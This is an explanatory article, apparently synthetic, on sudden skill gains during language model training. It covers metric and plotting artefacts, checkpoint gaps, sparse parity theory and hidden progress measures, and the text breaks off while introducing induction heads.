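# Sudden skill gains in language model training compared with sparse parity

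## What counts as a sudden gain during training

Language models improve smoothly on average as they train, but individual skills do not always improve smoothly. A model may do no better than guessing at a task for a long stretch of training, then learn to do it well within a small part of the run. Researchers have called such episodes breakthroughs, phase transitions and emergence. They still disagree about how many are real changes in the model and how many result from the way researchers scored or plotted its performance.

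Sparse parity, a much smaller setting than language model training, gives the clearest picture of sudden learning. A network sees n random bits, each plus or minus one, and has to predict whether the number of minus ones among k particular bits is even or odd, without being told which k bits matter. Small networks stay at chance for almost the whole run and then solve the task quickly, although their weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) move steadily towards the answer. Jumps in language models may or may not happen the same way. Comparing the two requires a definition of a jump, because a chart can show a jump when the model improved gradually, or a smooth curve when it improved suddenly.

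### What a training run leaves to measure

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models learn next-token prediction, in which the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The BERT family of models uses masked-token prediction, in which some tokens are hidden and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained models of this kind to study grammar, hiding about 15% of the tokens.

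The loss measures how poorly the model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a model that assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats on every token. Training lowers the average loss. At each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the loss on that batch. Researchers can measure progress through a run in steps, which count weight updates, or in tokens, which count the text the model has seen. With a fixed batch size the two measures are proportional, but models trained with different batch sizes reach the same token count at different steps.

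A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Researchers can give the same test to a series of checkpoints and plot the scores. They can also examine the model's internals. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier or surrounding tokens to draw information from. Anyone with the weights can see where a head attends. To find less visible information, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activations. A probe's success suggests that the activations contain the information in some form, but the probe can also do the learning itself. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolyPythias* that ordinary probes can map even random activations to the correct labels,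 so they added a penalty that favours simple probes.

Much of the work on training dynamics uses a few public sets of checkpoints. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the best known set, *Pythia*, for this purpose. It covers eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. All the models trained on a given copy saw the same data in the same order. Each run lasted 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which is about 2.1 million tokens per step and 300 billion in total. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. The checkpoints are therefore close together in the first few hundred steps, but from step 1,000 onward they are about 2.1 billion tokens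 apart.

The original suite has one run for each model size and dataset. A random seed determines a run's starting weights and the make-up of its batches, so one run isn't enough to tell how much of a curve is due to chance. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore added runs with nine more seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on the original schedule.

Newer suites span far more training text, but their first public checkpoints come later. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares three models with about a billion active parameters each. It reports that the first public checkpoint comes after about 2 million tokens for Pythia, 2 billion for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for OLMoE, a model from the same open family as OLMo. *Olmo 3* (2025), a more recent release in that family, comes with checkpoints from every stage of its development. If a skill forms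 within the first billion tokens, the earliest OLMo 1B checkpoint already has it, and the public checkpoints can't show how it formed.

### Locating the break

"Sudden" needs a definition that two people can apply to the same curve and agree on. Chen and colleagues use one that compares slopes. Let f(t) be any measurement at time t, and let Δ be a fixed distance along the time axis. Then

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

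The left bracket is the gain over the next interval, and the right bracket is the gain over the previous one. The break is the point where the former exceeds the latter by most, which is to say where the curve bends upwards most sharply. Take an invented accuracy series with Δ equal to 1,000 steps:

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
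| Score (%) | 25 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 45 | 70 | 78 | 80 |
| Slope difference | – | 1 | 0 | 17 | 7 | −17 | −6 | – |

The score rises by 1 point just before step 4,000 and by 18 points just after it, so the slope difference is 17 and the break is at step 4,000. The model still scores only 27% at that step, and its steepest climb comes later, between steps 5,000 and 6,000. A break in this sense marks the start of a gain, when the model still performs poorly.

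The formula always returns a break, even for a nearly straight series. In the series 20, 30, 42, 52, 61, 70, it finds one at the second point, with a slope difference of only 2, so the size of the difference needs to be reported along with its location. The result can also change with Δ. Where no checkpoint exists at the required distance, Chen and colleagues infer a value from the available ones, and the result then depends on how accurate that value is. Because a loss falls during training, one has to flip its sign before applying the formula, which would otherwise pick the point where the drop levels off.

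Other researchers date a skill to when its score crosses a threshold. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks at checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart and recorded the first checkpoint at which exact-match accuracy passed a fixed level. By that rule, different models picked up the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The agreement did not hold when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, switched from this kind of relative threshold to absolute levels because one odd value late in a Pythia run had raised the maximum and therefore the threshold. Thresholds work well for ordering skills, but crossing one is not evidence of a sudden gain, since a score that passes 50% may have been climbing for half the run.

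### What a flat stretch can mean

A sudden gain usually follows a plateau, a stretch of training in which the measured score or loss barely changes. A plateau suggests that the model is not learning the task, which may be true. The weights may be changing in ways unrelated to the skill until some later change makes it learnable, and in that case no measurement would have shown that the gain was coming.

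The network may instead be making hidden progress, which is internal change towards the solution that does not show up in the loss or the score. This happens in sparse parity. Hidden progress can be tracked with a progress measure, a number computed from the weights or activations that follows the network's approach to the solution. Better scoring of the outputs does not help much, since the outputs are still close to guesses.

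Partial progress looks the same on an accuracy chart, but here the model is improving at the task itself, and finer scoring of its outputs would show the improvement. Suppose the question is 347 + 585. An early model puts most of its probability on 9 as the first digit of the answer and guesses the rest. It has learned something about addition, but a test that accepts only 932 gives it zero, the same score as a model that answers at random.

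Telling these cases apart takes two extra measurements. One is a continuous metric, such as the probability of the right answer, that can register small improvements, and the other is a measure of the network's internal state. If the continuous metric rises during the plateau, there was partial progress. If it stays flat while the internal measure moves steadily, the progress was hidden. If neither moves, researchers can rule out only the internal changes they measured. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an argument by Krakauer and colleagues that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle by itself whether an ability is emergent, because that requires identifying an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. This seems right for the comparison with parity, at least in that a jump in accuracy fits all three cases equally well.

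### Scores that bend the curve

Exact-match scoring can turn a steady improvement in per-token accuracy into a jump in the score. Suppose an answer is four tokens long and only a perfect answer counts. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. As p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the exact-match score rises from 0.8% to 6%, 24% and 66%. At 0.8%, most readers of the chart would conclude that the model cannot do the task at all. The average number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount at each step, from 2.8 to 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4.

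In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that models improve smoothly at predicting single tokens, and that jumps appear when researchers choose a metric that requires many tokens to be right at once or gives no partial credit. They found that more than 92% of the abilities other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade that counts only the top-ranked option. They also rescored outputs from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition by the number of token edits separating them from the right answer, and the jumps became gradual slopes.

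Small test sets can also hide a low level of skill. A model with a true exact-match rate of 0.8% has about a 44% chance of getting none of 100 questions right. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every model in the family scored above chance, even on plain accuracy.

They studied model scale, however, not training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the paper whose definition they criticized, calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Each point on a scaling chart is therefore a different finished model. The p⁴ arithmetic also applies within a single training run, since it holds whatever makes p rise. But their evidence, a smooth trend across four sizes of GPT-3, does not show how any one of those models improved during training.

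Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and plotted each checkpoint's scores on twelve benchmarks against its training loss. On eight benchmarks, including reading comprehension and common-sense tasks, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU (multiple-choice exams in English), C-Eval (multiple-choice exams in Chinese), GSM8K (mathematical word problems in English) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Scores on these four began to rise at about the same loss for all three model sizes.

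If thresholded accuracy caused the flat stretch, a continuous metric should remove it. Du and colleagues tried two on MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Both showed the same tipping point, but the Brier score also improved somewhat before the threshold. That early improvement doesn't support Schaeffer and colleagues, because a model can improve its Brier score a great deal just by dropping unfounded confidence. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on one random option scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is better because lower scores are better, even though it has no more information about the answer. Before the threshold, the models in this study did no better than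 that uniform guess.

This is a good reply to the claim that metrics explain everything, and it comes from checkpoints of the kind that matter here. But Du and colleagues did not run the continuous metrics on the word problems, which they scored by exact match, so the original objection still stands there. The scores also climb gradually past the threshold rather than jumping. They are plotted against loss, which typically falls more and more slowly as training goes on, so the same climb would look more drawn out if plotted against training steps.

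A flat stretch may also hide progress, even on a continuous metric, because such a metric measures partial progress only on the task as posed. To do well on MMLU, a model must know the answer and also handle the format, with its lettered options. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the sudden gains on this exam to the format. If that is right, a model could accumulate the knowledge for a long time while the probability it gives to the correct letter stays at 25%. Still, the tipping points that Du and colleagues found also appear on continuous metrics, as do the breaks that Chen and colleagues found in grammar.

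### Gaps, axes and averages

A jump also needs enough checkpoints around it to show how quickly it happened. Pythia has none between step 512 and step 1,000, or between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens. That gap takes up 0.3% of the width of an ordinary chart of the whole run, so any change inside it looks vertical. Howe tested five Pythia models for the ability to continue a repeated random sequence, and all five gained it between these two checkpoints. The data fit a ten-step change and a steady ramp over 488 steps equally well. Two changes inside the same gap will also look simultaneous, even if one came first and made the other possible. The only remedy is to train the model again and save checkpoints more often, which Pythia's public code and data allow.

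The horizontal axis can mislead readers as much as the gap can. Many training charts use a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling of the step count the same width. Suppose a skill grows at a constant rate, from 0% at the start to 100% at step 143,000. Halfway along a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, at step 378, the score is 0.3%. Nine-tenths of the way along, at about step 43,600, it is about 30%. The remaining 70 points fall in the last tenth of the chart, so steady growth looks like a breakthrough. A linear axis instead squeezes the first 1,000 steps into a sliver at the left edge.

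Researchers can therefore check whether a jump remains when they measure training progress differently. Chen and colleagues replaced the step count with the overall size of the weights, and their breaks remained. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition on a linear axis. They trained a model of 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, character by character, and tracked statistics such as the length of the words it produced and how many were real words. Several of these statistics shifted together at one point in training, where the loss curve showed nothing unusual. The evidence is thin because it comes from one tiny model and one small text, but a logarithmic axis cannot explain the shift.

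Averaging usually hides jumps. Suppose ten runs each jump from 0% to 100%, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000, and so on up to step 10,000. Their mean rises by 10 percentage points every 1,000 steps, even though no single run ever scores between 0% and 100%. The same thing happens within one run when a score or loss is averaged over many examples. If only one token in a thousand depends on some skill, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops by 5 nats, the average loss falls by only 0.005 nats.

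Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for jumps of this kind. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and recorded the loss on each output digit every 20 steps. When they grouped the digits by the shape of their loss curves, the groups largely matched positions in the answer, because the model learns different positions at different times. No group isolated carrying a one, since at most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. They then split each loss change into contributions from movement along particular directions in weight space and grouped the digits again. In one of the new groups, 97% of the digits involved a carry. Using the slope-difference formula of Chen and colleagues, they also found breaks after the average loss had levelled off in 36% of the new groups, but in none of the groups from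 the ordinary loss curves.

So a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that nothing abrupt happened. It is less clear how far the result supports real jumps in skill, because a sharp improvement along one direction in the weights can coincide with a decline along another, leaving the model's performance on the example almost unchanged. Kangaslahti and colleagues have shown that small models can suddenly change how they get their answers, but such a change is not quite the same as a sudden gain in what the models can do.

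An average over seeds can rise smoothly even if no single run performs at that average level. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 or more small transformers per setting on counting and addition, identical except for the seed, and 80 per setting on MMLU and on forming English questions. In many settings, the runs fell into two clusters, successes and failures, even when measured with a continuous loss. As model size increased, the share of successful runs and the mean both rose gradually, while the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. Zhao and colleagues varied model size and training data and compared finished runs, so their result doesn't show when a jump happens within a run.

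Whether this is a problem for the public checkpoints depends on the skill. Van der Wal and colleagues compared fifty runs and found that training went through much the same phases whatever the seed. Only two runs, both at 410 million parameters, stood out for their final accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found clusters in the harder skills but not in the ordinary training loss. A mean over Pythia seeds is therefore probably a fair summary of broad benchmarks, but for a skill that a model only just manages to learn, it is better to plot each run separately.

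## How a network learns sparse parity

In an (n, k) parity task, each input is n bits, x₁ to xₙ, each either +1 or −1. The label y is the product of k of these bits, and the learner isn't told which k. So y is +1 if an even number of the k bits are −1, and −1 if an odd number are. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) describe a light bulb wired to n switches, only k of which work. Flipping any working switch turns the bulb on or off. The learner can't flip the switches itself and sees only random settings of all n and whether the bulb was on for each.

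### Why a near miss earns nothing

Suppose the hidden bits are 1, 2 and 3, so that y = x₁x₂x₃, and the learner guesses bits 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying the guess by the label gives +1 whenever the two agree and −1 whenever they disagree:

x₁x₂x₄ · x₁x₂x₃ = x₃x₄

The bits x₁ and x₂ drop out because the square of +1 or −1 is always 1. This leaves the product of two independent random bits, which is +1 half the time. So the guess has 50% accuracy and zero correlation with the label, just like a guess of bits 7, 8 and 9. For any two sets of bits, the same cancellation leaves the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the sets, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1 unless the sets are identical. Guessing fewer bits doesn't help either, since x₁ alone and x₁x₂ are also uncorrelated with the label.

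A learner that has identified k−1 of the k relevant bits gets the same feedback as one that has identified none. When learning addition, by contrast, knowing even one digit of the answer helps.

A network's output can be a mixture of many parities, and its correlation with the label is then the weight of the correct parity in the mixture. A network can therefore do slightly better than chance before it has finished learning, if its output contains a little of the correct parity.

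### The cost of learning from averages

The main obstacle to learning sparse parity is the computation needed to find the set of hidden bits that fits the data, not the amount of data. With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets. Each label can at best halve the number of candidates, so 15 labels could in principle be enough, and the number of examples needed grows only like k log n.

Computer scientists have a lower bound on this work for learners that rely on averages. In the statistical query model, a learner can ask only for the average of some quantity over the whole distribution, not for single examples, and the answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Because different parities are uncorrelated, any one query can correlate noticeably with only about 1/τ² of them. If the hidden set isn't among those, the answer carries essentially no information, as *From Approximation to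 Emergence* (2026) explains. The learner has to cover all the candidates, so the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least of order n^k. At a fixed tolerance with k = 4, doubling n raises the minimum number of queries about 16-fold. The usual shorthand is n^Ω(k) queries, meaning n raised to a power that grows at least in proportion to k.

The bound applies to neural networks because each training step also uses an average, the gradient over a batch. Edelman and colleagues restate it for training in terms of four quantities: the number of parameters, the number of steps, the precision of the gradients (which larger batches improve) and the probability of success. If all four are too small for the number of candidate sets, the noise can keep the whole run independent of the answer for some choice of hidden bits. A short run can succeed only with a very large network, very precise gradients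 or a lot of luck.

The bound does not apply to some other algorithms, such as Gaussian elimination. Each noiseless example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can find the hidden bits from about n examples in about n³ operations, but it fails once a small share of the labels is wrong.

### Training runs without lucky breaks

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained fifteen kinds of network on parity to see how close ordinary training comes to this limit. Most were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, or single neurons with unusual response curves such as a zigzag or a sine wave. One was a PolyNet, which multiplies k weighted sums together. The researchers varied n from 10 to 30, k from 2 to 4 and the batch size from 1 to 1,024, along with the starting weights and the loss function. Every batch contained fresh examples,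 so the networks could not succeed by memorising.

For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. This threshold is low, but most settings easily exceeded it when the batches were large enough. Small transformers also learned the task, but less reliably, and they needed batches of at least 16 and a different optimiser.

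The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), where k is the number of hidden bits. This is surprising because nothing in the networks or their starting weights favoured answers that depend on only a few bits, and a blind search through weight settings would take time exponential in n. With a constant learning rate, however, the exponent increased as n grew, so the scaling was near the limit only on small tasks.

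Most of the training curves had a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error. The training times suggest that the network was not searching at random until it hit the answer. If a search tries random sets until one works, about one run in ten finishes within the first tenth of the average time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none finished far ahead of the median, though some took much longer.

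The timing also depended more on the starting weights than on the data. Runs with the same starting weights but different random batches finished at similar times, while runs with different starting weights finished at very different times. This suggests that noise in the batches was not driving a search, since the finishing times would then have been less predictable even with the starting weights fixed.

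The researchers also tried wider networks, with up to 3 million neurons, on problems with three hidden bits among 30, 40 or 50. As width increased, the time to solution levelled off, and the extra width mainly removed the slowest runs. If each neuron were searching separately, a network with a thousand times as many neurons should have finished about a thousand times sooner.

Luck can matter when the starting weights are sparse. Edelman and colleagues gave each neuron only a few non-zero starting weights, so in a wide network some neurons happened to start with weights on useful bits. Those neurons could learn from fewer examples, and the network did act like a parallel search. The finding that there are no lucky early runs therefore applies to standard starting weights, not to parity learning in general.

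The networks were not doing Gaussian elimination, which fails when labels are noisy. When Barak and colleagues randomly flipped 49% of the labels, a network with 100 neurons could still find the hidden bits, although it took far longer.

Two of the fifteen designs had no plateau. Both were two-layer networks, one with 100 neurons and one with 1,000, that raised each neuron's weighted sum to the power k. Their error fell in a roughly straight line from the start, and it fell faster with more neurons and larger batches. Ordinary networks of the same widths, whose neurons output zero below a threshold, still had plateaus. The loophole described earlier seems to explain this. Each neuron's output contains a small amount of the correct parity, and many neurons together could make it visible. Barak and colleagues leave the explanation open. The hardness of parity does not produce a plateau by itself,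 and the architecture also has to keep progress from showing in the error.

### The signal in the first gradient

If the networks aren't searching at random, something must be guiding them towards the hidden bits, and an example small enough to count by hand shows what it is. In this example, n = 5 and k = 2, and the hidden bits are 1 and 2, so y = x₁x₂. One neuron adds up the five bits, each with weight 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The loss is −y times the output.

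The neuron is active on the 16 of the 32 possible inputs that have at least three bits equal to +1. Changing weight i changes the output in proportion to xᵢ on those inputs and has no effect on the other 16. The gradient for weight i is therefore minus the average of y·xᵢ over all 32 inputs, with the product counted as zero where the neuron is inactive.

For weight 1, y·x₁ = x₁x₂x₁ = x₂. Among the 16 active inputs, x₂ is +1 in 11 and −1 in 5, because an input with mostly +1 bits is more likely to have +1 than −1 in any given place. The average over all 32 inputs is (11 − 5)/32 = 0.1875. Weight 2 gives the same result by symmetry.

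For weight 3, y·x₃ = x₁x₂x₃, and nothing cancels. This product is +1 in 7 of the active inputs and −1 in 9, so the average is (7 − 9)/32 = −0.0625. Weights 4 and 5 behave the same way.

The gradient is three times as large on the hidden bits as on the others. A training step raises weights 1 and 2 and slightly lowers the rest. The first gradient is enough to identify the two hidden bits, even though a single neuron of this kind can't represent their parity.

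This works because multiplying the label by a hidden bit removes that bit from the parity, leaving k−1 bits, while multiplying by any other bit adds one, making k+1. Whether the neuron is active is a majority vote among the inputs, and a majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity than with the larger one. Mathematicians call a function's correlations with parities its Fourier coefficients, so Barak and colleagues call this difference between the correlations a Fourier gap. The gap is consistent with wrong guesses having zero correlation with the label, because accuracy compares the label with the network's answer, whereas the gradient also depends on when the neuron is active.

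The signal is weak, however. In a batch of 32 random examples, chance typically shifts each of these averages by about 0.12, which is about the gap between 0.1875 and 0.0625. One batch could easily suggest the wrong bits, but the noise averages out over many batches. As n grows, the gap shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), and the number of examples needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of the gap, like n^(k−1). On this account, a network takes a long time to learn parity because it has to accumulate a weak signal over many examples, which also explains why no run learns parity early by luck.

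The example relies on an even k. A majority vote has no correlation with parities of an even number of bits, so when k is odd, the correlations for k−1 and k+1 bits are both zero and the gap disappears. Adding a constant (a bias) to the neuron's sum breaks the symmetry and restores the signal.

Barak and colleagues used the gap to prove that a two-layer network learns parity when k is even, the starting weights are all ±1 and the batch size is of order n^k. Batches that large give a gradient estimate precise enough to reveal the hidden bits after a single step. The proof doesn't cover the small-batch runs, which are the ones with long plateaus. For other starting weights and response curves, the evidence is numerical. The researchers computed the gap over every possible input on small tasks and often found it comparable to the gap for the majority vote.

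In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved that a method using only the sign of each gradient entry needs about n^(k−1) examples, compared with about n^(k+1) in Barak and colleagues' theorem. Each example supplies one quantity per input weight, or about n per neuron, so the total is about n^k, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The number of steps grows only like log n because each batch is very large. Larger batches can therefore greatly reduce the number of steps before the network learns the parity, even though the task is no easier.

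A larger network can also learn parity from a less precise gradient. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that a single neuron connected to all n bits can identify any k-bit parity from one gradient if the gradient's error is below about n^(−(k−1)/2). If the network instead uses groups of neurons, each connected to k−1 of the bits, a fixed level of precision is enough, but the network needs on the order of n^(k−1) neurons.

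### Where the plateau comes from

A weak signal explains why the network takes a long time to improve, but not why it then improves suddenly. To explain the sudden improvement, Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network they call a disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the n bits into k equal blocks, each containing exactly one hidden bit, computes a weighted sum within each block and multiplies the k sums together. The sign of the product is its prediction.

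Suppose k = 3 and call the hidden bits a, b and c, so y = abc. The loss is −y times the output, so the gradient for a weight in the first block is minus the average product of y, that weight's bit and the other two sums. If the bit is a, then y·a = bc. Averaging b times the second sum leaves only the weight on b, because the terms from other bits average to zero. Averaging c times the third sum likewise leaves only the weight on c. If the first-block bit is anything other than a, the gradient is zero.

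So with unlimited data, only the three relevant weights move, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If they all start at 1, they stay equal, and their common value w obeys

dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t).

The weight doubles by t = 0.5, reaches 10 by t = 0.9 and goes to infinity at t = 1. (It can do so because this loss keeps rewarding larger outputs.)

Now suppose each block has 10,000 bits. Its sum is w times the hidden bit plus 9,999 irrelevant bits with weight 1, which add up to a random number typically around 100 in size. If that number is smaller in size than w, the sum has the same sign as the hidden bit. If it is larger, the sum's sign is equally likely to be right or wrong. A random sign in any one of the three blocks makes the product random too. If q is the probability that the random number in a given block is smaller in size than w, the error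 is therefore (1 − q³)/2.

| Share of total time | Relevant weight w | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 49.97% |
| 97.1% | 35 | 49.0% |
| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 6.5% |

The error falls to 49% only when w is about 35, after 97% of the total time. Nearly all the visible learning happens in the last 3%, although the weights follow the same equation throughout.

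The end is so sudden because the relevant weights speed up one another's growth and because all three blocks have to be right at once. The cube in q³ sharpens the curve as the fourth power did for the four-token answer, but the parity network produces a single output, so the blocks can't be scored separately without looking inside the network.

This example illustrates a theorem that holds for k ≥ 3 hidden bits. At least 1 − O(m^(1−k/2)) of the training time passes before the error reaches 49%, where m is the number of bits per block. For k = 3, the remaining share shrinks like 1/√m, so with a million bits per block the error would reach 49% after about 99.7% of the time. The proof also covers random starting weights if the product of the relevant ones is positive, which is true half the time.

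With two hidden bits, the error falls much less suddenly. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, which gives ordinary exponential growth. By the same calculation, with 10,000 bits per block, the error reaches 49% a little over halfway through the training needed to reach 1%. Some of parity's suddenness therefore comes from the number of factors multiplied together, and a skill that needs only two components might improve much less suddenly.

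This derivation assumes unlimited data, infinitely small steps and a network that already has the bits sorted into suitable blocks. Barak and colleagues also proved that the network learns with random batches of any size, even a single example, given a suitable learning rate and favourable starting signs. Their upper bound on the number of steps is about m^(2k−1), much higher than the number they observed.

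### How to see progress behind a flat curve

A progress measure makes this sort of change visible. Barak and colleagues define one as any function of the training state that helps predict how much longer the run will take. By that definition, if an algorithm works through a fixed list of candidate sets, the number it has already tried is a progress measure, even though the algorithm learns nothing on the way. Finding a progress measure therefore rules out a memoryless search but reveals little about the mechanism, so a useful measure has to be tied to the solution itself.

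The most direct measure of progress on parity is the size of the weights on the relevant bits. In the researchers' plots, these weights drift away from the rest during the plateau, and the loss starts to fall only once they are larger than all the weights on irrelevant bits. But plotting them requires knowing which bits are relevant.

Weight movement, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, avoids that requirement. Noise in the batches makes each weight take a random walk, but the relevant weights also drift steadily. The drift grows in proportion to the number of steps t and the noise only in proportion to √t, so the drift eventually dominates. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of network on random labels. Its weights also moved, but the weight-movement curve looked clearly different.

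They also tracked the Fourier gap during training. In ten runs with a single sine-shaped neuron, the gap was positive at the start and tended to grow, so the signal got stronger as the network learned. Their theory doesn't explain this growth. They computed the gap by going through all 2ⁿ inputs, which is feasible only for small n.

Whether such a measure looks gradual depends partly on how it is plotted. In the disjoint-PolyNet, w goes from 1 to 35 during the plateau and from 35 to 200 in the next 2.4% of the time. On a chart scaled to the final value, w seems to jump, while a plot of 1/w is a straight line. Both charts are accurate, so "the weights move steadily" means that they move continuously in the right direction, though not necessarily at a constant speed.

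*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to small transformers learning modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. These networks grokked, meaning they fit their training examples early but handled new ones only much later. The researchers worked out the finished network's algorithm, which treats addition as rotation around a circle, and built progress measures from its parts. By these measures, the algorithm formed gradually while performance on new examples was still poor. Parity networks can grok too, when trained repeatedly on a small, fixed set of examples.

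According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers still typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. This works for explaining a jump after the fact but is much less useful for predicting one, because nobody can build the measure until some model has learned the skill.

### Four tests for real cases

Sparse parity gives a fairly precise picture of one way sudden learning can happen. One can ask four questions to find out whether a jump in a language model's skill happened the same way.

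The parity comparison is doubtful if a language model's probability of the right answer climbs long before its accuracy does, because in most parity runs the loss is as flat as the accuracy before the jump. The parity network is "at chance" only in the sense that no feasible test detects an advantage. For the disjoint-PolyNet at 90% of the total time, it would take roughly 16 million test examples to distinguish the network's answers from coin flips. In a blog post, *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), Barak compares hidden progress to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises smoothly, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. This seems closer to partial progress, since anyone watching can measure the height of a jump, whereas in parity someone has to examine the network's internals.

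When a network learns sparse parity, the relevant weights grow throughout the plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found something similar in a one-layer transformer trained to take 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The share of attention on the correct positions rose notably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. In a language model, the internal component behind a skill may also grow gradually, or it may appear all at once shortly before the skill. If it appears all at once, it is a precursor whose own jump needs explaining. Distinguishing the two cases requires checkpoints close enough together to show the component half-formed.

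In sparse parity, a learner's accuracy barely improves until it has found all the hidden bits. The transformer in Gopalani and Hu's experiment could improve with only a partial solution. The first output in their task was a copy of the first input, and the network learned it quickly while the rest of its answers were still poor. The same run therefore had hidden progress in its attention and partial progress in its output. With some functions, the loss falls at each stage of a partial solution, and a model learning many parities together can also improve in a series of separate jumps. A staircase in the overall loss therefore doesn't show whether a single skill was learned in stages or in one jump.

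For parity, the waiting time before the jump depends mainly on the starting weights and on n and k, which determine how weak the signal is. The order of the data matters much less. The best evidence comes from changing a suspected cause and seeing whether the jump moves. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start of training, the plateau became shorter, and when they scaled it down, the plateau became much longer. Giving the network a fully trained attention layer largely removed the plateau, but giving it other trained parts did not, so learning where to attend was the bottleneck in that task.

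Public checkpoints already allow a weaker test, which is to compare random seeds. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes on a text-repetition task. The runs learned the skill at very different steps, and some of the smaller models never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The variation between runs resembles parity's sensitivity to starting weights, but changing a Pythia seed also changes the batches, so we can't tell from these runs which caused it. To separate the two, researchers would have to train repeatedly from the same starting weights on differently ordered data, as Barak and colleagues did with much smaller networks.

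## How induction heads form in language models

The best-documented sudden gain in language model training is in continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to attention heads that form early in training, within a small part of the run.

### Two heads that complete a repeated phrase

Suppose a story begins "Mrs Quimby locked the gate" and reaches the word "Mrs" again several sentences later. A model can predict "Quimby" without knowing anything about the character, by finding the earlier "Mrs" and copying the word after it. (For simplicity, each word here is one token.)

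A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for every token in the text. Each layer adds information to these vectors, which later layers can use. An attention head computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from each vector up to that point. It then draws information mainly from the positions whose keys best match the query.

To predict the word after the second "Mrs", the model needs to find the word that followed the first "Mrs". This takes two attention heads in different layers. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it, so the vector at "Quimby" contains the information that the previous word was "Mrs". In a later layer, an induction head compares the second "Mrs" with this copied information. The match is at "Quimby", so the head attends there and raises the probability of "Quimby" as the next token.

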